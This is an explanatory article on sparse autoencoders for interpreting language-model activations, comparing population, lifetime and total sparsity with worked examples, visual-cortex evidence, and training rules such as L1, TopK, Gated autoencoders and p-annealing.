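# Which notion of sparsity gives faithful features in sparse autoencoders

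## What sparse autoencoders do and what counts as a faithful feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the larger network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each of its layers. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list that it learned in training. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one feature, meaning a property that the larger network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this word begins with S". Each direction belongs to one hidden unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, which may or may not match a feature.

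### Why single neurons are hard to read

A feature sometimes corresponds to a single neuron, which is one entry of the activation vector. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that one is active reveals very little about the input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

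The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks. The explanation builds on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many if they may overlap slightly. A network in superposition uses these overlapping directions, so each neuron responds a little to many features.

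Overlapping features interfere with each other: when one is present, the others look slightly present too. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, in two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that are rarely present together rarely interfere, so superposition is more useful when features are sparse.

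Sometimes the features cannot be recovered from the activation at all. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one is present, a simple nonlinear readout recovers it exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel to zero and the activation is the same as when no features are present, so no autoencoder could tell the two cases apart.

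Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, found that sparse sums of directions described the token embeddings of several small language models much better than they described random Gaussian vectors. They also measured sparse activations in every layer of four small BERT models. On synthetic data, their measure tracked the true number of active features only up to about twenty, so it is better evidence that activations are sparse than of how sparse they are. Some models, however, represent days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, which no single direction captures, though Shi and colleagues note that a similar circle can arise when a layer compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features. The word "feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would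 reliably dedicate a neuron", but admitted that this is slightly circular.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write x for the activation. The autoencoder first computes a vector z with one entry for each latent, and then builds a reconstruction x̂ out of it:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. A latent is active, or fires, when its entry in z is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one latent, c is a fixed offset, and the columns together make up the dictionary. Dictionaries are usually overcomplete, with many more latents than the activation has dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on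 Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token.

Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity among the latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the early work S(z) was the sum of the entries of z, known as the L1 penalty. Some later designs drop the second term and impose sparsity through a hard rule about which latents may be active. Without a further constraint, an autoencoder trained with the L1 penalty could halve every entry of z and double every column of D, which would reduce the penalty without changing the output. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one.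 Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each latent's value by the length of its column before they add up the penalty.

A small example shows the parts at work. Suppose a layer has just two dimensions. The feature "in French" has the direction (1, 0), and the feature "about cooking" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length one, and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap a good deal. A token in a French recipe carries the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. Its activation is

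x = 2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Taking the dot product of x with each feature direction gives 2.6 for French and 2.2 for cooking. Both values are too high because each includes some of the other feature. An encoder with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) and no offsets corrects for this. It returns 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 for the first latent and 1 for the second, which are the true strengths. The decoder multiplies these by the two feature directions and adds the results, which recovers x = (2.6, 0.8) exactly. The L0 of this input, its number of active latents, is 2.

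### Why reconstruction alone cannot settle the dictionary

If we add a third latent with direction (0, 1) to the dictionary, the same activation has infinitely many exact reconstructions. The strengths (2, 1, 0) and (2.6, 0, 0.8) both work, as does every point on the line between them, such as (2.3, 0.5, 0.4). Minimizing the number of active latents excludes the points in between, which use three latents, but leaves the two endpoints tied. The L1 penalty favors (2, 1, 0), because its strengths sum to 3 rather than 3.4. This is the correct answer here because the network built the activation from the first two directions. If the network had built the same activation from the first and third directions, the L1 penalty would still favor (2, 1, 0), which would then be wrong.

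An autoencoder with no sparsity rule has a worse problem. If it has two latents for each dimension, one for the positive part of the coordinate and one for the negative part, it can reconstruct every possible activation perfectly without learning anything about the network. The same construction works after any rotation of the axes. Bricken and colleagues compare the task to inverting a very rectangular matrix, recovering a long vector from a short one, which is possible only because the long vector is mostly zeros.

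Sparsity does not always favor the correct features either. In the French recipe example, a single latent aimed along (2.6, 0.8) can reconstruct the activation with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of about 2.72, both lower than for the correct pair. The rest of the data counts against this latent, because the dictionary has a limited number of latents and this one is of little use for French texts about football. Recovering the correct features therefore depends on statistics over many activations, the size of the dictionary, and the exact sparsity rule.

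The encoder is also fairly weak, since it makes one pass and doesn't search for the sparsest solution. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that stronger, iterative methods might find features that the network itself cannot access.

### Three things people call faithfulness

A dictionary can be faithful to the activations, in that it reconstructs them accurately. This sense of faithfulness is the easiest to measure and the least informative. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions. Their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the network stores (0.5, 0.2) because the second and third nearly cancel. The autoencoder assigns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the stored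 activation perfectly but make the strongest feature appear weaker than the first and omit the third.

The network's own compression causes that failure, and no decoder could repair it. But training can also produce a dictionary that reconstructs much of the activations without recovering the true features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which the activations came from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each dictionary had exactly 3,200 latents. Two widely used designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a latent pointing close to them. Such failures are not inevitable, since a design that fixes the number of active latents on every input recovered 99.9% of the directions when features fired at a constant rate.

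In the second sense, a latent is faithful if it matches one of the features that generated the data. Its direction should be that of the feature, and it should fire when, and only when, the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows that a latent can meet the first condition but not the second. He trained autoencoders on a toy network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 latents whose direction closely matched a feature's never fired when that feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a degraded one. This happens partly because the usual matching score ignores sign. When two features point in opposite directions, one latent counts as a match for both, yet it can fire for only one of them.

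In principle, an autoencoder can be faithful in this sense under certain conditions, even when features outnumber dimensions. Cui and colleagues prove that an autoencoder trained on reconstruction alone recovers the true features when they are so sparse that more than one is rarely present at a time, but not in general. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a modified training procedure recovers all of the features under a particular statistical model of the activations. It is unknown whether real activations meet the conditions of either proof.

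Researchers test whether a latent also has a causal role in the network's behaviour by setting it to zero (ablation) or to a chosen value (steering) and observing how the output changes. Training does not use these effects, so they provide an independent check. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Although the latent affected these predictions, it did not fully match Arabic script, since it failed to activate on several instances of the common prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent activated instead.

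Conversely, some of Bal's latents never fired for their feature, so ablating them did nothing, but steering along their direction changed that feature's output quite specifically. Shi and colleagues accordingly grade claims about features on six levels and distinguish identifying a direction from showing that the network uses it.

Here "faithful" has the second sense wherever the true features are known, which in practice means synthetic data. Nobody has the list of true features for a language model, so researchers use causal tests and probes instead. A probe is a linear classifier trained on activations, using labelled examples, to detect a property chosen in advance. It gives an imperfect reference for how well a latent could track that property, because it may detect something the network never uses or miss something that is there. Shi and colleagues show that if two independent, equally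 common features share one dimension as opposites, no linear probe can explain more than half the variance of either, even when a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly.

### Three ways for latents to go wrong

Dead latents are among the most common failures in sparse autoencoders. A latent is dead if it never fires over a long run of inputs, which Templeton and colleagues set at 10 million tokens.

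In feature splitting, several narrower latents divide up one general concept. For example, a sparse autoencoder might have separate latents for poodles, terriers and other breeds but none for dogs in general, so a researcher looking for everything on dogs has to know to check all of them.

In feature absorption, a general latent does not activate on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. For example, a latent that seems to represent all dogs might not activate on text about poodles, because a separate poodle latent activates instead.

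Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found both feature splitting and feature absorption in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One dictionary had separate latents for words beginning with a capital L and words beginning with a lower-case l. Another had a latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". The split is easy to spot and may be harmless. The failure to fire on "short" is more troublesome, because it can't be seen in the examples on which the latent fires.

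### Where the limit on activity falls

All of these failures can occur even when reconstruction is perfect, because they concern which latents fire on which inputs. A sparsity rule acts on that pattern, which can be drawn as a table with a row for every input, a column for every latent, and a mark wherever the latent is active. The number of marks in a row is that input's L0, and the share of rows marked in a column is that latent's firing frequency. A training method can limit the marks in each row (population sparsity, in neuroscience), the marks in each column (lifetime sparsity), or only the total. Two dictionaries with the same average L0 can distribute their marks very differently. The question is whether latents match features better when training enforces sparsity per input, per latent, or only in total.

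## Population sparsity and lifetime sparsity

The terms population sparsity and lifetime sparsity come from research on vision, where the rows of the table are images, the columns are neurons, and each entry is one neuron's response to one image. A code has population sparsity if each image excites only a few neurons, and lifetime sparsity if each neuron responds to only a few images. *Sparse Filtering* (Ngiam, Koh and colleagues, 2011) argues for population sparsity on the grounds that a picture contains only a few of the many objects that could appear in it, so describing it should take few features. It argues for lifetime sparsity on the grounds that a feature should help tell pictures apart, which it can't do if it is active on most of them.

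For a long time, most researchers recorded single neurons, which gives lifetime sparsity, and inferred population sparsity from it. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, credit Willmore and Tolhurst with pointing out in 2001 that the difference between the two matters.

Willmore and Tolhurst computed both properties for several model codes. They measured lifetime sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when most responses lie near the average and a few are extreme. Across the codes, lifetime sparsity was uncorrelated with population sparsity. Codes made of Gabor-like filters, which respond to edges at a particular place and angle, had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparsity. Principal components analysis (PCA), a standard method for compressing data, had the highest population sparsity, although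 it has no rule that enforces sparsity.

### One formula for rows and columns

The usual measure in this literature goes back to Treves and Rolls, and Vinje and Gallant gave it its present form. For n responses r, none of them negative, it is

S = (1 − (mean r)² / mean(r²)) / (1 − 1/n)

To measure population sparsity, researchers compute S from the responses of n neurons to one image, then average it over images. To measure lifetime sparsity, they compute S from one neuron's responses to n images, then average it over neurons.

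The ratio in the numerator is 1 when all responses are equal and 1/n when only one is above zero, so S runs from 0 (dense) to 1 (sparse). Responses of (2, 2, 2, 2) give 0, (8, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, and (6, 2, 0, 0) gives 0.8. If m of the n units are equally active and the rest are silent, S is (n − m)/(n − 1). Doubling every response leaves S unchanged, but adding a constant lowers it, so background firing makes a code look denser. For example, adding 1 to each response in (6, 2, 0, 0) gives (7, 3, 1, 1) and lowers S from 0.8 to 0.53. S is undefined when all responses are zero.

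Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, also use a simpler measure called activity sparseness, which is one minus the share of neurons above a threshold. In a sparse autoencoder most latents are exactly zero, so the natural threshold is zero and the measure becomes 1 − L0/n, where n is the number of latents. This measure treats weakly and strongly active latents the same.

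### Three tables with four marks each

Two small tables each have one kind of sparsity without the other, and a third has both. All three have four inputs, four latents and four active cells, written as 1.

| | Diagonal | One full column | One full row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Input 4 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
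| L0 of each input | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Firing frequency of each latent | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| Average L0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S across latents (population) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S across inputs (lifetime) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

(The averages of S leave out rows and columns that are all zeros.)

In the full-column table, every input has only one active latent. But it is always the same latent, so its activation gives no information about which input is present, and the other three latents are dead. In the full-row table, each latent is active on just one input, but it is the same input for all four, so the other inputs have no active latents to describe them. Only the diagonal table is sparse in both senses.

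All three have an average L0 of 1, and this follows from a piece of bookkeeping. Let A have a 1 wherever latent j is active on input i, and let there be N inputs and M latents. Adding up the marks row by row or column by column gives the same total, so

average L0 = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = Σⱼ ((1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ) = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M

where fⱼ is the firing frequency of latent j. Average L0 is the sum of all the firing frequencies. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of 34 million latents, where the average L0 was below 300, the average latent therefore fired on fewer than 9 tokens in a million. Anyone who reports an average L0 has thereby reported the average firing frequency too.

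Being sparse in both senses doesn't make a dictionary faithful. Suppose the four inputs are a French recipe, a French match report, an English recipe and an English match report, and the network represents two features, "in French" and "about cooking". A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature:

| | "In French" | "About cooking" | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| French match report | 1 | 0 | 1 |
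| English recipe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| English match report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table also has four marks and an average L0 of 1, and each latent fires on half of the inputs. Another dictionary could add a separate latent for the French recipe, pointing along the sum of the two feature directions. The French latent would then fire only on the French match report, and the cooking latent only on the English recipe. The reconstruction would be just as good, the average L0 would fall to 0.75, and S would be 1 in both directions. But the French latent would fail to fire on a French text, which is feature absorption. If the true features overlap on some inputs, as these do, the faithful table is not the sparsest one.

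### Evidence from the visual cortex

Recordings from real neurons give some evidence that the two kinds of sparsity go together, though part of it is weaker than it looks. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques. They recorded about a thousand neurons in each animal's primary visual cortex (V1) by two-photon imaging, in which active cells light up under a microscope. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's peak. The average image strongly excited 0.49% of the neurons in one monkey and 0.42% in the other. The average neuron responded strongly to 0.49% and 0.41% of the images, respectively.

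The two averages had to match because Tang and colleagues applied the same threshold to the same table in both counts. The match is therefore not evidence for their inference that the two kinds of sparsity occur together. In the first monkey, 6.0 neurons for each of 2,250 images makes 13,500 strong responses, and 11 images for each of 1,225 neurons makes 13,475, with the small gap due to rounding. Most individual neurons also responded strongly to only a few images. The arithmetic does not guarantee this finding, which rules out anything like a full column.

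Arithmetic doesn't force the graded measure to agree in the two directions, so agreement there is more informative. Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, review an experiment by Franco and colleagues on 29 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area, with 20 pictures. They report the ratio (mean r)²/mean(r²) itself, so a lower value means a sparser code. It averaged 0.77 both for single neurons across the pictures and for single pictures across the neurons. The two averages were also close in the hippocampus (0.34 and 0.33), the amygdala (0.811 and 0.813) and the taste cortex (0.745 and 0.708). Rolls and Treves attribute this agreement to the neurons' independence. In the inferior temporal data, the average correlation between two neurons' response profiles was only 0.049.

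However, Franco and colleagues first rescaled every neuron in that experiment to the same average firing rate. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues studied the same part of the brain with a much larger dataset of 674 neurons and 806 images. Using kurtosis to measure sparsity, they found that population sparsity was higher than lifetime sparsity. They attributed the gap mainly to differences in the neurons' dynamic ranges, since some neurons' responses varied a great deal from image to image and others' varied very little. Rescaling the neurons to the same average rate would remove at least some of these differences.

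Berkes and colleagues state that the two averages are identical if the units are statistically independent, but the units also have to be about equally active. Every latent in the full-column table is constant, and therefore trivially independent of the others, yet the two values of S are as far apart as they can be.

Even so, changes in the dependence between neurons seem to matter. In Vinje and Gallant's *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, stimulating the area around the patch of the visual field that drives a V1 neuron increased both kinds of sparsity, while the responses of pairs of neurons became much less correlated. In 15 ferrets, Berkes and colleagues found that both kinds of sparsity fell between eye opening and adulthood, while the neurons became more dependent on each other.

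In 2011, Willmore, Mazer and Gallant examined the assumed link between lifetime and population sparsity and showed that the two need not be correlated. They also showed that a code can have high lifetime sparsity regardless of how many spikes it uses. When they measured lifetime sparsity in three successive visual areas of the macaque, V1, V2 and V4, they found no increase from one to the next, which counts against the idea that the visual system simply maximizes lifetime sparsity.

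A nearly full column may even be common in the brain. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, reanalyzed 12 sets of recordings from seven areas of the macaque cortex. They correlated the population's responses to each pair of stimuli and averaged over pairs. The result is 0 if each stimulus excites a different random set of neurons, and 1 if the same neurons always respond in the same way. It was never below 0.59 and reached 0.98. Two simulated populations, one at 0 and the other at 1, had the same population sparsity, so the standard measure cannot distinguish these cases. In their model, a key cause of the high correlations was that neurons differ in their spontaneous activity. Latents have no such spontaneous activity, but some fire very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on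 more than a tenth of tokens.

A simulation produced something like the full row. In *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012) trained 256 model neurons on natural images, each learning independently. Each neuron responded sparsely, but the population was highly redundant because most neurons had learned to detect much the same pattern. When the researchers divided each neuron's response by a signal that grew with the activity of the whole population, the neurons learned a much wider range of patterns.

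### Dispersal

A code has high dispersal if activity spreads evenly over its units. PCA shows that a code can look sparse without having high dispersal. Its first few components account for most of the variation among images, so they are active on almost every image while the rest are barely active. Each row of the table then looks sparse, but the same few columns are active in almost every row. Willmore, Watters and Tolhurst, in *A comparison of natural-image-based models of simple-cell coding*, compared PCA with a model by Olshausen and Field that learns an explicitly sparse code. After they controlled for image processing and filter size, the explicitly sparse code was somewhat sparser, but by less than they had expected, and they needed a measure of dispersal to distinguish the two clearly.

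Sparse filtering, the method of Ngiam and colleagues, enforces population sparsity and dispersal and has no separate term for lifetime sparsity. It has no decoder and does not try to reconstruct its input. Training repeats three steps:

1. Divide each feature's values by the square root of the sum of their squares over all examples. Every feature then has the same mean square, which enforces dispersal.
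2. Rescale each example's list of feature values to length one.
3. Add up the absolute values of all the entries, and adjust the weights to make this sum smaller.

The third step rewards population sparsity because the second step gives every list a Euclidean length of 1. Among such lists, (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 1 and (½, ½, ½, ½) has a sum of 2, and the sum is smallest when a single feature is active. For these lists, S = (mean r)²/mean(r²) equals the square of the sum divided by n, so the sum and S measure the same property.

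Ngiam and colleagues argue that lifetime sparsity then follows. If each example has few active features, the table must contain many zeros. If the features are also equally active, those zeros must be spread about evenly among them, so every feature is zero on many examples. They report that the features they trained did have lifetime sparsity.

The argument is exact if "equally active" means firing equally often. With M latents and an average L0 of k, each latent then fires on a share k/M of the inputs. Sparse filtering instead equalizes the latents' mean square activation, which does not guarantee lifetime sparsity. Suppose there are 100 inputs and 101 latents. One latent is active at strength 1 on every input, and each of the others is active at strength 10 on a single input of its own. All 101 latents have a mean square of 1 and every input has just two active latents, but the first latent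 is never off. In this example, the sum in the third step is only about 9% above its lowest possible value. A rule that aims for lifetime sparsity through dispersal therefore has to even out how often latents fire, because evening out their strength is not enough.

Perfect evenness may not be desirable either. Ngiam and colleagues say that high dispersal isn't strictly necessary for good features. They value it because it prevents the same features from being active all the time and leaves fewer features inactive. Features of language also differ enormously in how often they occur. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, so a faithful latent for it should fire on about 0.13% of tokens, regardless of how often other latents fire.

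### What each training rule fixes

The term "sparse autoencoder" has shifted in meaning from one notion of sparsity to the other. In 2011 Ngiam and colleagues listed sparse autoencoders among the methods that explicitly optimize lifetime sparsity, referring to versions that set a target for each unit's average activity. The sparse autoencoders now trained on language models mostly act on rows or on the total. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, distinguishes the early L1 penalty, which only encourages sparsity, from TopK, which sets all but the k largest latents to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues chose TopK because it controls sparsity directly.

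*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats most of these rules as ways to allocate a fixed number of nonzero activations during training. TopK gives every token the same number. Mutual Choice, which is nearly the same as BatchTopK, fixes only the total for a batch. Feature Choice gives each feature a set number, so it is a strict frequency target. An L1 penalty doesn't fix the number of activations but penalizes their size, so the average L0 depends on the strength of the penalty and on the data.

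The small tables from earlier illustrate these differences. The comparison below assumes that every active latent has strength 1 and that each rule aims at an average L0 of 1. It shows only which tables each rule permits. Which of those tables the autoencoder learns depends on the reconstruction error.

| Rule | What it fixes | Diagonal, full column, full row | The faithful French and cooking table |
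|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Only a price | Permits all three, at the same cost | Permits it, at the same cost |
| TopK, with k = 1 | Each row | Excludes the full row | Excludes it, because the French recipe needs two latents |
| BatchTopK, with an average of 1 | The total | Permits all three | Permits it |
| Frequency target of ¼ for every latent, strictly enforced | Each column, and so the total | Excludes the full column | Excludes it, because both latents fire on half of the inputs |

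## Penalties on active latents: L1 and its replacements

An L1 penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation on an input, so one latent at 4 adds as much as four latents at 1.

Most researchers would rather penalize L0 directly. But L0 changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, and finding the sparsest reconstruction is NP-hard. L1 is the usual substitute in sparse coding. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, called it the most natural choice for sparse autoencoders but noted that few papers used it. Several instead pushed each unit's average output towards a fixed target. By 2023 this had changed, and both Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues used L1 to train their autoencoders on language models.

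### Exact zeros and shrinkage

The simplest case has one latent, whose decoder column has length one, and an activation that lies along that column at strength a. If the latent takes the value z, which can't be negative, the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

The slope of this loss is −2(a − z) + λ, which reaches zero at

z = a − λ/2

If a is below λ/2, the loss rises as z increases from zero, so the best z is exactly zero. This happens because the slope of the penalty is λ however small z is. With a penalty of λz², the slope shrinks to zero as z does, so the best z, a/(1 + λ), is positive whenever a is.

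The constant slope also lowers the values of latents that stay active, an effect known as shrinkage. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 comes out at 2.5, one of strength 1 at 0.5, and one of strength 0.4 at zero. Weaker features lose a larger share of their strength, and the weakest lose all of it. Overlap between directions changes the amount lost. In the French recipe example, where the two directions have a dot product of 0.6, each latent loses λ/3.2 instead of the λ/2 it would lose without overlap, so with λ = 1 the strengths 2 and 1 become about 1.69 and 0.69.

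*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) credits Wright and Sharkey with a version of the formula in which the shrinkage is cd/2, for a penalty coefficient c and d dimensions. The two versions agree if the reconstruction error is averaged over dimensions rather than summed. To correct shrinkage after training, the paper freezes the encoder, so that the same latents fire as before, and then trains the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent on reconstruction error alone.

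The derivation also shows that the penalty weakens if the decoder columns can grow freely. If the column has length L, the latent contributes Lz to the reconstruction, and the best contribution is a − λ/(2L). With λ = 1 and L = 100, the penalty subtracts only 0.005 and zeroes out only features weaker than that, so it barely enforces sparsity. The usual remedies are to fix L at one or to penalize Lz instead of z, and either restores a − λ/2. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) recommended fixing L before the work on language models.

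Several groups have measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders. Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the set of latents that fired on each input, then searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. The values tended to rise in autoencoders trained with L1 but not in TopK autoencoders, which have no penalty. Bal ran a similar test on his toy network, and the values rose by 22.5% with L1 and fell by 0.05% with TopK.

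In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measure the overall bias with a single number, γ, chosen so that dividing every reconstruction by γ minimizes the reconstruction error. An unbiased autoencoder has a γ of 1, and shrinkage lowers it. In the one-latent case with a = 1 and λ = 1, γ is 0.5. The paper reports values below 1 for L1 autoencoders, with the bias growing as λ increases.

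### A price on total activity

Autoencoders compute the L1 penalty one input at a time, which makes it look like a rule about rows. But training minimizes the average loss over many inputs. If zᵢⱼ is the value of latent j on input i, the average penalty over N inputs is

(λ/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = λ(f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + … + f_M m_M)

where fⱼ is latent j's firing frequency and mⱼ is its average value when it fires. Each product fⱼmⱼ is that latent's mean activation over all the data. The penalty is therefore a price on total activity, and moving activity from one row or column to another leaves it unchanged. A latent that fires on 10% of tokens at an average of 0.5 costs exactly as much as one that fires on 0.5% of tokens at an average of 10.

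L1 sets no upper limit on how many latents fire on a given input. Suppose an input contains 50 features of strength 1, all at right angles to each other, and λ is 0.2. All 50 latents then fire, each at 0.9, while an input that contains one such feature activates one latent. This flexibility suits data in which some tokens carry more features than others. L1 also sets no lower limit on how often a latent fires, since a dead latent adds nothing to the penalty. It penalizes each unit of activation equally, whether a latent fires on half of all tokens or only rarely, so it does not single out dense latents.

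The penalty also encourages merging two features into one latent, as in the French recipe example, and this is part of the incentive for feature absorption.

Nobody can predict the average L0 from λ before training. When Bal raised λ about 33-fold, from 0.003 to 0.1, L0 fell only from 14.7 to 4.4. Over the same range, the share of the network's 22 features that had a latent pointing close to them rose from 15% to 77%, so the choice of λ made a large difference to the dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, uses an automatic tuner that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a chosen target.

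### Gated autoencoders

A ReLU encoder uses the same number to determine whether a latent fires and how strongly. Suppose the encoder computes the French latent as a plain dot product with the French feature's direction. An English recipe with cooking at strength 1 then gives 0.6 on the French latent, which is a false positive. An offset of −0.6 removes it, but also lowers the activation for a French text of strength 2 without any cooking from 2 to 1.4. In the two-dimensional example, a better encoder row could cancel the overlap, but no row can cancel all of it when thousands of overlapping features share a space with fewer dimensions.

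The Gated autoencoder, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, separates the two decisions. For each latent it computes two numbers from the activation:

gate = w·x + b₁

value = ReLU(s(w·x) + b₂)

The latent outputs its value if the gate is above zero, and zero otherwise. The gate and the value use the same direction w and differ only in scale and offset, so the design adds just two parameters per latent.

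The sparsity penalty should then fall only on the gate. But the gate's decision is a step from off to on, which again has no usable slope. The training loss gets around this with three terms:

1. The squared error of the reconstruction that uses the gated values.
2. An L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate numbers.
3. The squared error of a second reconstruction, made from the positive gate numbers alone with a frozen copy of the decoder.

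The third term forces the gate numbers to carry information about which features are present. The L1 penalty still shrinks them, but the final reconstruction doesn't use their size. Freezing the decoder copy prevents the shrunken numbers from distorting the dictionary. The second reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%.

The main experiment compared Gated and L1 autoencoders on a one-layer language model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The L1 autoencoders had 50% more latents so that both kinds took similar compute to train. The comparison measured how well each language model predicted text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activation. At every site tested, the Gated autoencoders gave a better trade-off between this measure and L0, and at many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same result. Their γ was also close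 to 1.

Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of that gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took trained L1 autoencoders, froze their directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This corrected the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the Gated autoencoders remained. The L1 penalty had therefore not only lowered the latents' values but also led to worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling after training can't repair.

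The directions were worse for reconstruction, but that doesn't establish that they were less faithful. Human raters judged the interpretability of 342 latents without knowing which method had produced them, though a lapse in the blinding revealed the site of some. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), a difference too small and uncertain to show that one method was better. The L0 comparison may also somewhat overstate the Gated design's advantage, because L1 autoencoders tend to have many very weakly active latents. Deleting those after training might have closed part of the gap.

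### Bending the penalty towards a count

Another fix keeps the ordinary encoder and changes the shape of the penalty. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sum of the latents' values with a sum of powers, Σ zᵖ. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches zero, every positive value contributes nearly 1, and the sum approaches L0. A latent at 4 adds 16 times as much to the penalty as a latent at 0.25 when p = 1, but only about 1.7 times as much when p = 0.2.

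The slope of the new penalty is λpzᵖ⁻¹. With p = 0.2, that is about 0.07λ at z = 4 and 1.26λ at z = 0.1. Strong latents therefore shrink very little, while weak ones are pushed toward zero harder than under L1. But a low p makes the loss non-convex, and in early experiments, training with a fixed low p tended to get stuck in poor solutions. The p-annealing method starts training at p = 1 and steadily lowers p to 0.2. After each change, it rescales λ so that the penalty on recent batches stays roughly the same size.

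Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. Board games make it possible to list candidate features, such as "there is a knight on f3". For each one, they found the latent that best detected it and computed that latent's F1 score, which is 1 only if the latent has no misses and no false alarms. The dictionary's coverage is the average of these scores.

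Autoencoders trained with p-annealing consistently had higher coverage than those trained with a constant L1 penalty, and about the same coverage as Gated autoencoders, which take more compute to train. They also had less shrinkage than the L1 baseline. In some cases, Gated autoencoders preserved the game model's predictions better.

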